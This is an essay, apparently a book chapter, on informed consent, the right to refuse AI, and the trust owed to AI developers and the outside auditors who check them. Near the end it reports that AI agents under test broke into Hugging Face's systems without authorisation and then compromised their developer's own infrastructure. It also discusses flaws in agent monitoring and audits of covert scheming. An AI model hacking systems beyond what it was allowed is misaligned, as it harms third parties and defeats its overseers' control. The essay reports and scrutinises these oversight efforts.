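The refusal condition requires that the person have an alternative she can live with, since almost anyone can say no to almost anything. Whether she has one depends on what would happen to her next if she said no. If the patient with the AI note-taker says no, her doctor types the notes and she gets the same care, but if the man with the mole says no, he gets a large bill or no examination.

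A terrible alternative to consenting doesn't always mean that somebody has done wrong. A woman with a burst appendix may die without surgery, but the surgeon didn't cause that danger, and he must not operate if she refuses. It would be different if he withheld her painkillers until she signed the consent form, because he would then be making refusal even worse for her than her illness already makes it.

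A person isn't free to refuse if someone will punish her for it, so it matters who will know that she refused and what they can do to her. O'Neill wrote in 2003 that prisoners, soldiers and people who depend on others often have an ordinary capacity to consent but cannot refuse, which undermines any consent they give. An office worker is in a milder version of this position when her manager asks whether anyone minds an AI system recording the meeting, because she can object but he decides whether she gets promoted.

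Codes of research ethics have become stricter about the right to refuse and withdraw. *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* quotes the Nuremberg Code, which let a subject end an experiment if he had reached a physical or mental state in which continuing seemed impossible to him. The World Medical Association's later Declaration of Helsinki sets no such condition, and it requires researchers to tell people that they may refuse to take part, or withdraw at any time, "without reprisal".

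The person also needs time to decide. She should be able to say "I'll tell you on Thursday" and still get the same offer. A doctor who asks about the note-taker with her finger on the record button gives the patient no time. AI agents can easily create this problem by asking for permission in the middle of a job. "This fare expires in four minutes, shall I book it?" may be accurate, but the customer would have had time to think about her budget if the agent had asked before it started searching.

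Finally, she needs a way to withdraw if she changes her mind next month. With the note-taker, she might tell the receptionist, after which the doctor stops recording and the company deletes what it holds. If nobody at the clinic knows whom she should tell or what would then stop, she probably can't withdraw, whatever is written on the form.

### Yes, or do without

Even a patient with plenty of time and nothing to fear chooses from options that somebody else has set. Sociologists make this point when they charge that "patient autonomy" is only a right to accept the treatment offered or go without. O'Neill asks anyone who doubts this to consider what happens to a patient who demands a treatment that isn't available. She grants that patients in a commercial system such as the American one may be able to shop around for doctors, but professional judgement and the financial limits of managed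 care still restrict what they will find.

She also reports a less obvious criticism, that a right to refuse can shift responsibility onto the patient. Once he has signed, the hospital can answer his complaint with the old legal maxim that a willing person suffers no wrong. He may have felt powerless throughout and still be recorded as having chosen the treatment that failed. Something similar could happen to a person who clicks "approve" on forty of an agent's actions in an hour. The company would have forty records of her permission even though she had hardly decided anything.

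Hospitals have to limit the options they offer patients, but their reasons for leaving an option out matter. A dermatologist who doesn't offer a useless cream is using the judgement her patients came to her for. But if a clinic stops offering human review because software is cheaper, it removes an option that many patients might have wanted.

The man who stays in the software's queue hasn't shown that he trusts it, either. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from her Reith Lectures for the BBC, argued that where people have no choice, their conduct is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. She was discussing polls in which the British public claimed to trust hardly anybody, yet the same people drank the tap water, took the medicines and were cross when a hospital delayed their operations. People who mistrust tap water can boil it or buy bottled water,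 so she thought that when people have options, their behaviour is a better guide than what they tell pollsters. Without options, we have only what they say, which is weak evidence because people can easily say they mistrust the water company.

O'Neill's examples also show that it can be hard to tell whether people have a choice. Bottled water is a minor expense for some households and a serious one for others. She concedes that organic food may cost more, but adds that it is still cheaper than eating out. Some families can't afford either. Such a family may drink tap water because they trust it or because bottled water is too expensive. To infer trust from what people do, we need to know how hard it would have been for them to do something else. The same applies to companies that treat the number of people using an AI product as a sign of confidence in it.

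### Changing one's mind

O'Neill argues that consent should be rescindable wherever possible, meaning that people can take it back. A patient who knows she can stop at any time has a veto over what happens next. The veto lets her check that nobody is coercing her, just as the leaflets and fact sheets let her check that nobody is deceiving her.

O'Neill acknowledges that this right has limits, since a surgeon can't put an appendix back. But a patient can refuse further chemotherapy, stop taking a drug, leave a trial, or take back permission to use her tissue in research. What people lose by refusing also varies. Research subjects lose only their place in the study, and tissue donors lose a chance to be generous, whereas patients who refuse surgery go without that treatment.

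The argument has a weakness, because a person's being able to leave doesn't prove that nobody pressured them to agree. A woman whose husband bullied her into the first round of chemotherapy may face the same bullying before the second, and her veto protects her only if she can use it safely. Leaving can also become harder over time without anyone intending it. After an agent has managed her email, calendar and bookings for a year, a user may no longer know which accounts it can open or how she used to manage without it.

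Withdrawing consent doesn't undo what has already happened. *Consent as a compositional act* distinguishes revoking consent, which ends it, from cancelling it as if it had never existed. Research done before a patient revoked her consent still had that consent, and researchers can't undo their past use of her data. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Taipei, which covers health databases and stores of tissue, lets people ask at any time for their identifiable data to be withdrawn, but this affects only future use.

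This matters a great deal if a company trains AI systems on the data it collects. Suppose a less careful clinic uses a note-taking company that trains its product on patients' recordings. A patient withdraws in June and the company deletes her recording, but the model it trained on that recording in April is still in use. To let patients withdraw before their recordings are used, the company would have to wait before training on new ones and tell patients when it will start. The man with the mole has the same problem with any medical records his agent has already forwarded.

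### A right to refuse the software

In 2020, the bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued that patients should have a right to withdraw from diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. They gave three kinds of reason. First, part of a doctor's role is to help patients form their preferences and act on them. Many people arrive at an appointment not knowing how much pain they would accept for another year of life, and they may work it out by talking to someone. Second, AI systems can be biased and opaque. Third, patients may have rational concerns about AI's long-term effects on health care and society.

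The reason about society is unusual because a patient can hold it even if she expects the software to diagnose her correctly. She may not want to help bring about a health service in which nobody meets a doctor. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020), a reply to Ploug and Holm, agrees that the right should exist but rejects basing it on patients' rational interests, because somebody would then have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. Suppose one woman refuses a skin classifier because she has read that it does badly on dark skin, and another refuses it because she believes that God did not intend machines to judge the body. If only rational concerns count, the hospital has to rule on the second woman's theology. Hospitals don't do this when an adult refuses a blood transfusion, and it seems better to let people refuse AI without giving a reason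 too.

A more serious difficulty is that such a right takes up dermatologists' time. When a patient refuses surgery, the surgeon is free to do something else, but a patient who refuses the classifier still wants a diagnosis, so a dermatologist has to assess her unaided. Suppose this takes ten minutes for a mole, while checking the software's assessment takes only two. Each refusal then takes eight extra minutes, in which the dermatologist could have seen four more patients. A clinic can manage this if few people refuse, but not if half of them do, or if it has already let most of its dermatologists go.

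One compromise is to let people refuse AI but make them wait longer for a doctor. This is fair if the wait reflects how many doctors there are. But if the clinic makes the wait longer than necessary to discourage people from asking for a doctor, it is punishing those who refuse AI.

Refusing the software may also harm the patient herself. If it finds more cancers than the clinic's doctors do, she may die of one it would have caught. That risk alone can't override her right to refuse, because medicine already lets competent adults refuse treatments that would save their lives. But her doctor has obligations too, and may reasonably decline to read a scan without the software if that seems unsafe, just as a surgeon may decline to operate in a way he considers dangerous. The patient must then once again choose between accepting the software and going without the service. The argument from harm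 is much stronger when a parent refuses on behalf of a child, who would bear the consequences without having chosen them.

*The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (Ploug and Holm, 2022) proposes a right that might be less burdensome, which is to ask for a second opinion on an AI-supported diagnosis, not necessarily from a physician. This would help a patient who worries about mistakes but not one who wants to keep software out of her care. A later commentary with Ploug as lead author keeps this right. According to the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination*, it also calls for rights to request an explanation, to give or withdraw consent, and to refuse diagnosis or screening that uses publicly available data without consent. That last right would cover a system that looked for signs of depression in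 people's public posts, though those people might never learn that there was anything to refuse.

### Telling patients who have no say

Patients can't refuse software they don't know about, but hospitals use a lot of software, and few patients would want to hear about all of it. In a 2025 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, Michelle Mello and colleagues tie the duty to tell patients about AI partly to whether they can act on the information. This is sensible, if incomplete. A patient who is told about an AI note-taker can decline it, but telling her that software plans the cleaning rota makes the form longer without giving her anything to decline.

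But the hospital usually decides whether a patient can act on the news. If it offers no alternative to the software, it may see less reason to tell patients about it, and those with the least power would also get the least information. So "act on the news" should cover more than refusing. A woman who can't refuse the note-taker can still ask to read the note, and the man in the queue can complain, find a second opinion, or write to his representative.

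European law comes closer to giving people a right to refuse. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person give her side, contest the decision, and get a human to intervene. The rules are stricter for decisions based on health data, which generally require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

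The man with the mole has a good case if he lives in the EU, because no human looked at his photograph before the software gave him a twelve-week wait. A patient whose dermatologist consults a classifier probably doesn't, because a human makes the decision. But the word "solely" doesn't exclude every case in which a human has the final say. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same issue might arise if a doctor has stopped checking her classifier's results.

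A clinic that can't rely on the other exceptions may use the consent exception and ask patients to agree, which again raises the question of whether they can really refuse. To prevent empty agreement, the regulation requires consent to be freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give.

American rules vary by state and tend to require notice. Since 1 January 2026, Texas has required health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in connection with their care, no later than the day the care begins except in an emergency. A patient may therefore learn about the AI in the waiting room, and the rule doesn't entitle her to care without it. Illinois went further for psychotherapy in August 2025. A therapist there who records or transcribes a session and wants to use AI for supporting work must tell the client in writing what the AI is for and get the client's consent. The Illinois rule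 would better protect the patient who came to talk about her marriage.

### The plan that Microsoft's customers didn't hear about

Refusal can also fail because nobody tells the person about a good alternative. In late 2024 Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the Australian Personal and Family plans of Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel. Neilson (2025), in *Microsoft tricked customers into paying higher for AI, ACCC alleges*, reports that the yearly price rose from $109 to $159 for a Personal plan and from $139 to $179 for a Family plan.

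The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft in October 2025. The commission's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* alleges that Microsoft told about 2.7 million customers whose plans renewed automatically that they had to either accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel. In fact, they could keep their old features at the old price by moving to a "Classic" plan without Copilot. Maruccia reports in *Microsoft apologizes for upselling Copilot bundles, offers refunds to millions of users* that Microsoft offered customers this plan when they tried to cancel.

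A customer who disliked Copilot but needed Word for her job had no reason to start cancelling, so she was unlikely to find the Classic plan, which would have suited her. She may have understood Copilot very well, but she couldn't use this alternative because she didn't know what would happen if she said no. JURIST's *Australia Competition and Consumer Commission sues Microsoft for misleading consumers* (2025) quotes the ACCC's belief that many customers would have chosen Classic if they had known about it. If so, their renewals were poor evidence that they wanted Copilot, let alone that they trusted it.

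About a week after the ACCC sued, Microsoft apologised and admitted it "could have been clearer" about the plan without AI. It wrote to its customers and offered to refund the difference to those who moved to Classic. This let them withdraw more fully than people usually can, because money is easy to give back.

The apology did not settle the case, in which the ACCC is seeking penalties as well as redress. The case was still open in July 2026, when the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) started its own investigation and noted that the Australian and Italian regulators were separately pursuing Microsoft. British customers had received Copilot at no extra charge until their subscriptions ended. Microsoft then moved them automatically to a plan that cost annual subscribers £25 a year more than Classic, unless they chose another plan or left. They could switch to Classic only for a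 limited time. The CMA has not concluded that Microsoft broke the law.

### Choosing in the light of what one understands

Suppose a clinic does all of this well. A patient considering an operation she doesn't urgently need can explain it in her own words, can refuse without losing anything, and has a week to decide. During that week she chats with the clinic's AI assistant, which the clinic has instructed to persuade patients to agree, and she agrees. She seems to have understood the proposal and been able to refuse it. But O'Neill's sentence requires people to be able to choose "in the light of" their understanding, so it matters whether her understanding had much to do with her answer.

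Persuasion doesn't always break that link. The judges in the Montgomery case said a doctor may explain why she prefers one treatment. A patient who changes his mind because he has learned about a real risk is choosing based on what he knows. The link breaks when he would have been persuaded just as easily if the facts had been different.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive AI systems have become. In most of their experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI system, and compared the results with those of people who had chatted with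 an AI system about something neutral.

The AI systems beat every group of human persuaders. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, got about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back after practising against the AI system that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said in their place, but still lost.

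| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | Lead of the AI systems (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in an online tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The systems seem to have won by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the systems write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. With 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation, a person reads a new one about every 23 seconds, which leaves very little time to check any of them.

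Accuracy seemed to matter much less than quantity, since the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness across the groups better than the number of accurate claims did. People also couldn't tell when their partner was making false claims. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up, and false claims were as strongly associated with feeling that they had learned a lot as true claims were. A patient could feel well informed after such a conversation and still be wrong about the operation.

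The results don't show exactly how the claims worked, which matters a great deal for consent. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that each claim might add a little weight, that a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about, or that people might take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without thinking much about any of them. If a person hears 37 true claims and finds the one that matters to her, she has probably chosen better than she would have otherwise. But if she is swayed by the length of the list, her choice isn't based on her understanding, even if every claim is true.

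Most of this evidence is about opinions rather than consent to a proposal, but one experiment comes closer. People talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional canvasser, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. They presumably understood what a donation was, and they could keep the money. Those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than people who had a neutral chat, and those who talked to the AI system gave about 21p more. The experiment shows that a conversation can greatly change what people agree to while leaving them entirely free to refuse. If the facts about the charity were right, this may not have been a bad way to decide.

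The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who had talked about Save the Children got another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on what they gave. People may have forgotten the arguments, or the arguments may never have changed what they cared about.

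Patients may not respond in the same way. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, with at most a pound at stake. A patient deciding about her own body might examine the claims more carefully, or she might be too frightened to do so. The systems were also instructed to persuade. A clinic could instruct its assistant to explain the operation without trying to influence the decision, but the patient would have to trust that the clinic had done so.

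Before it operates, the clinic can still guard against persuasion by keeping the assistant's messages short and having somebody who gains nothing from the operation ask the patient, a few days after her last chat, why she wants it. She might say that 95 per cent of patients are free of pain within a month, when the true figure is 60 per cent. If she still wants the operation after hearing the correct figure, her choice no longer depends on the mistake, and if she changes her mind, she can still cancel.

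## Check the claims, directly or through others

The patient who thought that 95 per cent of people were free of pain within a month has now heard that the true figure is 60 per cent. She has no better evidence for the second figure than for the first, because both came from the clinic. Even if 60 per cent is also false, she has still understood a clear proposal and been free to refuse it.

So a proposal can meet both conditions in O'Neill's sentence and still be a lie.

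O'Neill said in the Reith Lectures that "well-placed trust grows out of active inquiry rather than blind acceptance." She thought people could place trust sensibly if they could trace a particular claim or promise to a particular source and run some checks on whether that source was truthful and reliable. They need to know about the person making the proposal as well as the proposal. Some philosophers think that anyone who makes such inquiries doesn't really trust the other person, but O'Neill describes people starting with a few questions and a short meeting, placing a little trust, and extending or reducing it as they see how the other party performs.

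### Checking a claim about a mole

Suppose the clinic tells the man with the mole that its software is "as accurate as a dermatologist". He can start by finding out who said so first. The receptionist read it in a leaflet, the clinic copied the leaflet from the developer's website, and the website cites a study the developer ran on 400 photographs. If he finds the same sentence on two health sites, he has learned nothing new unless those sites ran their own tests. O'Neill says that reading more copies of a newspaper, or more newspapers, doesn't make a story more credible, and that modern sources borrow freely from one another.

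He can then question the source. O'Neill admired Socrates' reason for publishing nothing: written words reach readers without their author there to answer questions. The man might email the developer to ask who took the photographs and how many of the moles were cancerous. The number of cancerous moles could matter a great deal, because if it was only 8 out of 400, a program that called every mole harmless would be right 98 per cent of the time. If the developer sends him the figures, he has something to check. If the developer replies only that accuracy is at the heart of everything the company does, he should trust the claim less than he did before he asked.

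He can't repeat the study, but he can test a small part of the claim. He could send in two photographs of the same mole, taken a minute apart, and compare the scores. If the scores differ a lot, something is wrong. If they match, he has learned much less, because a program can make the same mistake twice. Someone using a chatbot can do a similar test by opening one of the sources it cites and looking for the claim. One invented source is a good reason to doubt the others, though finding a real one does little to confirm them.

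He should also judge the developer's honesty, competence and reliability separately. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk at the Houses of Parliament, O'Neill mentions friends who are competent and honest but so forgetful that she wouldn't trust them to post a letter. Other friends are very confident but overestimate what they can do. An overall impression of "trustworthy" would miss these differences.

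The developer of the mole software might hide a bad result. It might report everything honestly but have tested the software on the wrong sort of photograph. Or it might run an excellent study and then change the software every month. The man needs different evidence to check for each of these failures. To judge the developer's honesty, he can check something it said against an independent source. To judge its competence, he needs results on moles like his, and to judge its reliability, he needs results over time.

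O'Neill's favourite evidence of trustworthiness comes from the shop where she buys her socks, which takes them back without asking questions. The shop has made itself vulnerable to her, and she thinks this is very good evidence that it believes what it says about its socks. This reasoning is sound for socks, because a shop that sold bad ones would soon be paying a lot of refunds. It is weaker for medicine. A clinic can refund the fee for a missed melanoma, but the patient may not discover the mistake for two years, and a refund won't make up for the harm. A swindler who plans to disappear next week can also promise refunds. A customer can judge such a promise better by asking what the company would lose if its claim were false, and how soon.

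### How often people check

All this could take the man an afternoon, and most people don't spend that long. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Among employees who used AI at work, 66 per cent said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56 per cent said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

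The 66 per cent figure is less alarming than it looks, because it counts everyone who did this at all, whatever was at stake. Someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday greeting can reasonably send it unchecked. The figure for mistakes is more worrying, and it may be too low, because people who never check their work won't find all of their mistakes. The survey is nearly two years old, and people may now check less because the systems make fewer obvious errors.

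Telling everyone to check everything would be a poor remedy. An employee who compares every line of an AI summary with the original document saves no time by asking for the summary. Many people, like the man with the mole, also lack the knowledge to check.

### More information can be harder to check

In 2002, O'Neill was sceptical of the popular solution that companies and public bodies should publish as much as possible so that anyone can check. She thought that deception is what really damages trust, and that transparency removes secrecy rather than deception. Patients tell their doctors secrets, and close relatives don't always tell each other about their finances or love lives, yet these relationships can involve a lot of trust.

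She also thought that publishing more could make inquiry harder. People flooded with unsorted information may not be able to tell which parts are true. As others copy, shorten and rewrite a claim, readers lose track of who made it and who stands behind it, so they have nobody to question. Publicity also changes what people write. A head teacher who knows that a pupil will read the reference may write something bland, and an engineer who expects her incident report to appear on the company's website may leave out her suspicion that a colleague switched off an alarm.

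O'Neill supports this argument by observing that distrust seemed to grow in the same years as openness. This is her weakest evidence, because two things can grow together without one causing the other, and earlier in the same lectures she doubts that trust has declined at all. Secrecy also protects many deceptions. Outsiders discovered the racial disparity in COMPAS's mistakes only because they could obtain its scores.

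She accepts that some kinds of openness reduce deception indirectly. Her argument is best read as a reason to consider who will use the information and what they will need. It doesn't show that companies should publish less.

### Accessible, intelligible, assessable and usable

Ten years later O'Neill sat on the working group behind the Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012), which turned this idea into four criteria for what it called "intelligent openness". Data must be accessible, or easy to find, and intelligible to those who want to scrutinise them. They must be assessable, so that people can judge how reliable the data are and how competent their creators were. They must also be usable by others.

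Putting a great deal of data online meets the first criterion but often none of the others. One member of the group wrote in *An intelligently open enterprise* (2012) that large-scale disclosure usually can't meet all four, and that preparing data properly costs between 1 and 10 per cent of research funding. The Royal Society says that making data useful to the public takes far more effort than making it useful to fellow specialists, and recommends concentrating on the data most relevant to the public.

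The criteria were for scientific data, but they work well for the "system card" that an AI developer publishes with a new model. The card describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it and what risks the developer found. The card for the mole software might include this sentence: "In a hospital's own trial, the software missed 9 of 150 melanomas in photographs that patients took on their phones, and biopsies confirmed every diagnosis." The man can understand this sentence, and he can judge it because it gives the numbers, the source of the photographs and the method of diagnosis. He can also ask which hospital ran the trial. The result is useful to him because his own photograph came from a phone.

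Suppose the card instead says, "Extensive testing with leading experts confirms outstanding performance." He can find this sentence just as easily, and he knows every word in it. But he can't assess it without knowing who the experts were or what they found, and it doesn't help him decide whether to see a doctor.

Real statements about AI testing differ in the same way. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. At the top of its post, METR (2026) told readers that "OpenAI's comms and legal team required review and approval of this post." Anyone can understand this, and it helps readers assess the rest of the post by giving them a reason to wonder what METR might have left out.

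Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will soon be assessing OpenAI's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Goodfire as saying it will have "deep access to OpenAI's internal models and systems", and asks what "deep access" means. It could mean that Goodfire can examine every model at any time, or only two models one day a week, so readers can understand the statement loosely but can't assess it.

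Even a perfect card would have to leave things out. The Royal Society recognises that people may keep data closed to protect privacy, safety, security or commercial value. If a tester finds a way to make a model help with a dangerous weapon, publishing a full account of the method would let others assess it easily but would be very dangerous. Somebody has to check such findings in private, and everyone else has to decide whether to believe that person.

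### Trusting the adviser

Scientists are supposed to "take nobody's word for it", but the Royal Society admits that most citizens have to rely on what they can judge about how scientists work.

O'Neill finds the same difficulty in informed consent, which she says "presupposes and expresses trust". The woman with the bad knee can't judge for herself what the surgeon tells her, so she might ask a friend who is a nurse. She then understands the operation much better, but only because she trusts the nurse. O'Neill concludes that informed consent is always important but can't be the basis of trust.

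This seems to create a regress for the standard. If the woman's trust in the surgeon depends on what the nurse told her, her trust in the nurse must be well placed too. She might check this by asking a doctor who has worked with the nurse, but then she is trusting the doctor. She must either keep asking forever or stop at somebody she hasn't checked.

The regress doesn't refute the standard, because the woman can apply the same two conditions to the nurse. The nurse is offering to tell her whether the operation sounds sensible, which is much easier to understand than knee surgery and easy to turn down. The woman also has better evidence about her friend than about a surgeon she met last week. She has known the nurse for twenty years, has heard her say "I don't know", and can see that the nurse gains nothing from the operation. The regress does refute the idea that a consent procedure can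 create well-placed trust among people who have no reason to trust anybody.

Checking through others doesn't always help. A stranger to the country with no friends in medicine may have to choose an adviser as blindly as he would have chosen a surgeon. Everyone also has to stop checking somewhere. O'Neill thinks there is no complete answer to the question of who will guard the guardians, and that at some point we just have to trust. So it is reasonable to ask only that people understand the proposal and have made the checks that someone in their position could make. If they had to verify everything their understanding depends on, nobody's trust would ever be well placed.

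Asking more advisers helps only if they can disagree with each other. Suppose surgeons recommend a needless knee operation one time in ten, and a second surgeon who examines the patient afresh fails to notice one time in five. The chance that the patient gets bad advice from both is

1/10 × 1/5 = 1/50,

or 2 per cent. Now suppose that half the time the second surgeon just reads her colleague's letter and agrees with it. She will then miss the mistake 60 per cent of the time, and the patient's risk rises to 6 per cent. If she always agrees with the letter, it goes back to 10 per cent and the second opinion is worthless, although the patient may feel much better for having had one.

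### What makes a checker worth trusting

Different checkers can find different problems. A dermatologist who uses the mole software can compare its answer with the mole in front of her, but she can't learn from one patient how often the software is wrong. An outside evaluator can measure that by running it on thousands of photographs, but he won't examine the patient or hear that his mole has grown. An auditor might find that the clinic stopped updating the software in March. A patient who hears that "experts have checked it" needs to know which of these they checked.

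Checking can also do harm. O'Neill complained in the Reith Lectures that Britain judged its professionals by indicators chosen mainly because they were easy to measure. Schools had a reason to pick the exam board with the easiest papers, and hospitals could shorten their waiting lists by concentrating on certain procedures, whatever the medical priorities. In her talk at Parliament, O'Neill recalls a midwife telling her that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby. An AI developer judged by a single safety score would have a similar reason to focus on the score rather than on safety.

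She proposed "intelligent accountability" instead. People would give an account of what they had done, including their failures, to others with enough time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it. Institutions would keep some freedom to run themselves, and their reports would not be wholly standardised or relentlessly detailed. But independent experts who rely on their own judgement may become too friendly with the people they are judging, and outsiders would find this hard to notice without standard measures. The best arrangement probably uses some standard tests to make comparison possible, and lets the checker choose others that the developer hasn't prepared for.

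Her proposal suggests four requirements for checkers. They need access to the evidence that could show the claim to be false, including evidence they wouldn't have known to request. They need to be independent, so that they don't lose money, work or friends by reaching an unwelcome conclusion. They need to be competent, which includes having enough time. And they need to be free to publish what they find, or at least to tell readers what they had to leave out.

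Freedom to publish is the closest thing here to the sock shop's refunds. A company that lets outsiders examine its systems and publish what they find makes itself vulnerable, which a company with a lot to hide would have good reason to avoid. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence for them. OpenAI also hopes to "foster trust" in its evaluations and safeguards. O'Neill would probably object to this second aim, because an assessment that finds serious faults ought to reduce trust.

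### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, to investigate how the agents had behaved. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail, so readers can judge the investigators as well as the findings.

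Their access was deep but narrow. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand full records of what agents had done and reasoned, and they had six days on its premises to study them. But OpenAI also set the dates they could cover. Earlier incidents in training were out of scope, as were the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation and its planned fixes. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a republished New York Times report, quotes Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, who thought the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened and arguably not the most important part. (The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as is the parent company of Mother Jones, which readers may want to bear in mind. Shlegeris's own organisation took part in the investigation, which makes his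 criticism harder to dismiss.)

The length of access mattered too. OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days, then asked them back twice to settle questions they had raised. For most of that time, they believed a word in the agents' messages meant a phase of a project. On the third visit they learned it was an agent's name. If their access had ended after the first two days, they would have had no chance to correct the mistake.

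Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. METR also depends on good relationships with AI companies, and the researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. This admission is good evidence that they were honest, but also that they weren't fully independent, because an investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't have to worry about being invited back.

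Nobody seems to doubt the researchers' competence, but they had far too much to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Wijk told the New York Times that this AI analysis was "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' own reasoning. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They noticed no cases of it lying to them, but the report says they weren't confident they would have detected it. Like a second opinion from a surgeon who has read her colleague's letter, this analysis may not have been independent.

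OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but it had agreed at the outset that the researchers could describe their terms and state whether the removals had affected anything important. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it in the report. METR and Redwood also examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents that summer, but readers of that review had less information. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws they found in its working safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

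The Hugging Face report is therefore fairly good evidence of what the agents did during one week. The researchers had no permission to check whether OpenAI has solved the problem, so the report is not evidence that it has.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would take part. thezvi quotes their terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

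| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | Covers one training run |
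| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Lasts six weeks, with no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms are better than the summer's in some ways. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, compared with three people for six days. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors will get source code, training data and monitoring systems where an evaluation needs them. That is some of what outsiders need to find out why a model misbehaves. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR asked after the break-in that investigators be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

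But the assessors don't have the access of an employee. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. This may be a sensible way to protect trade secrets, but it also means that an employee who thinks her managers are hiding something has to let them know she wants to talk about it.

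Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired think the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, writes that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it fired them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. They have inside knowledge and possibly a grudge, so it helps that outsiders can check their main complaint against the published terms. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees.

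The publication rules are among the better parts of Apollo's agreement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions, and if OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can tell readers so. Readers of Apollo's reports should therefore be able to see roughly where information is missing.

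Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is harder to judge. Its work will mostly help OpenAI's researchers fix their models, which thezvi compares to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. This could be evidence of either Goodfire's independence or its closeness to OpenAI.

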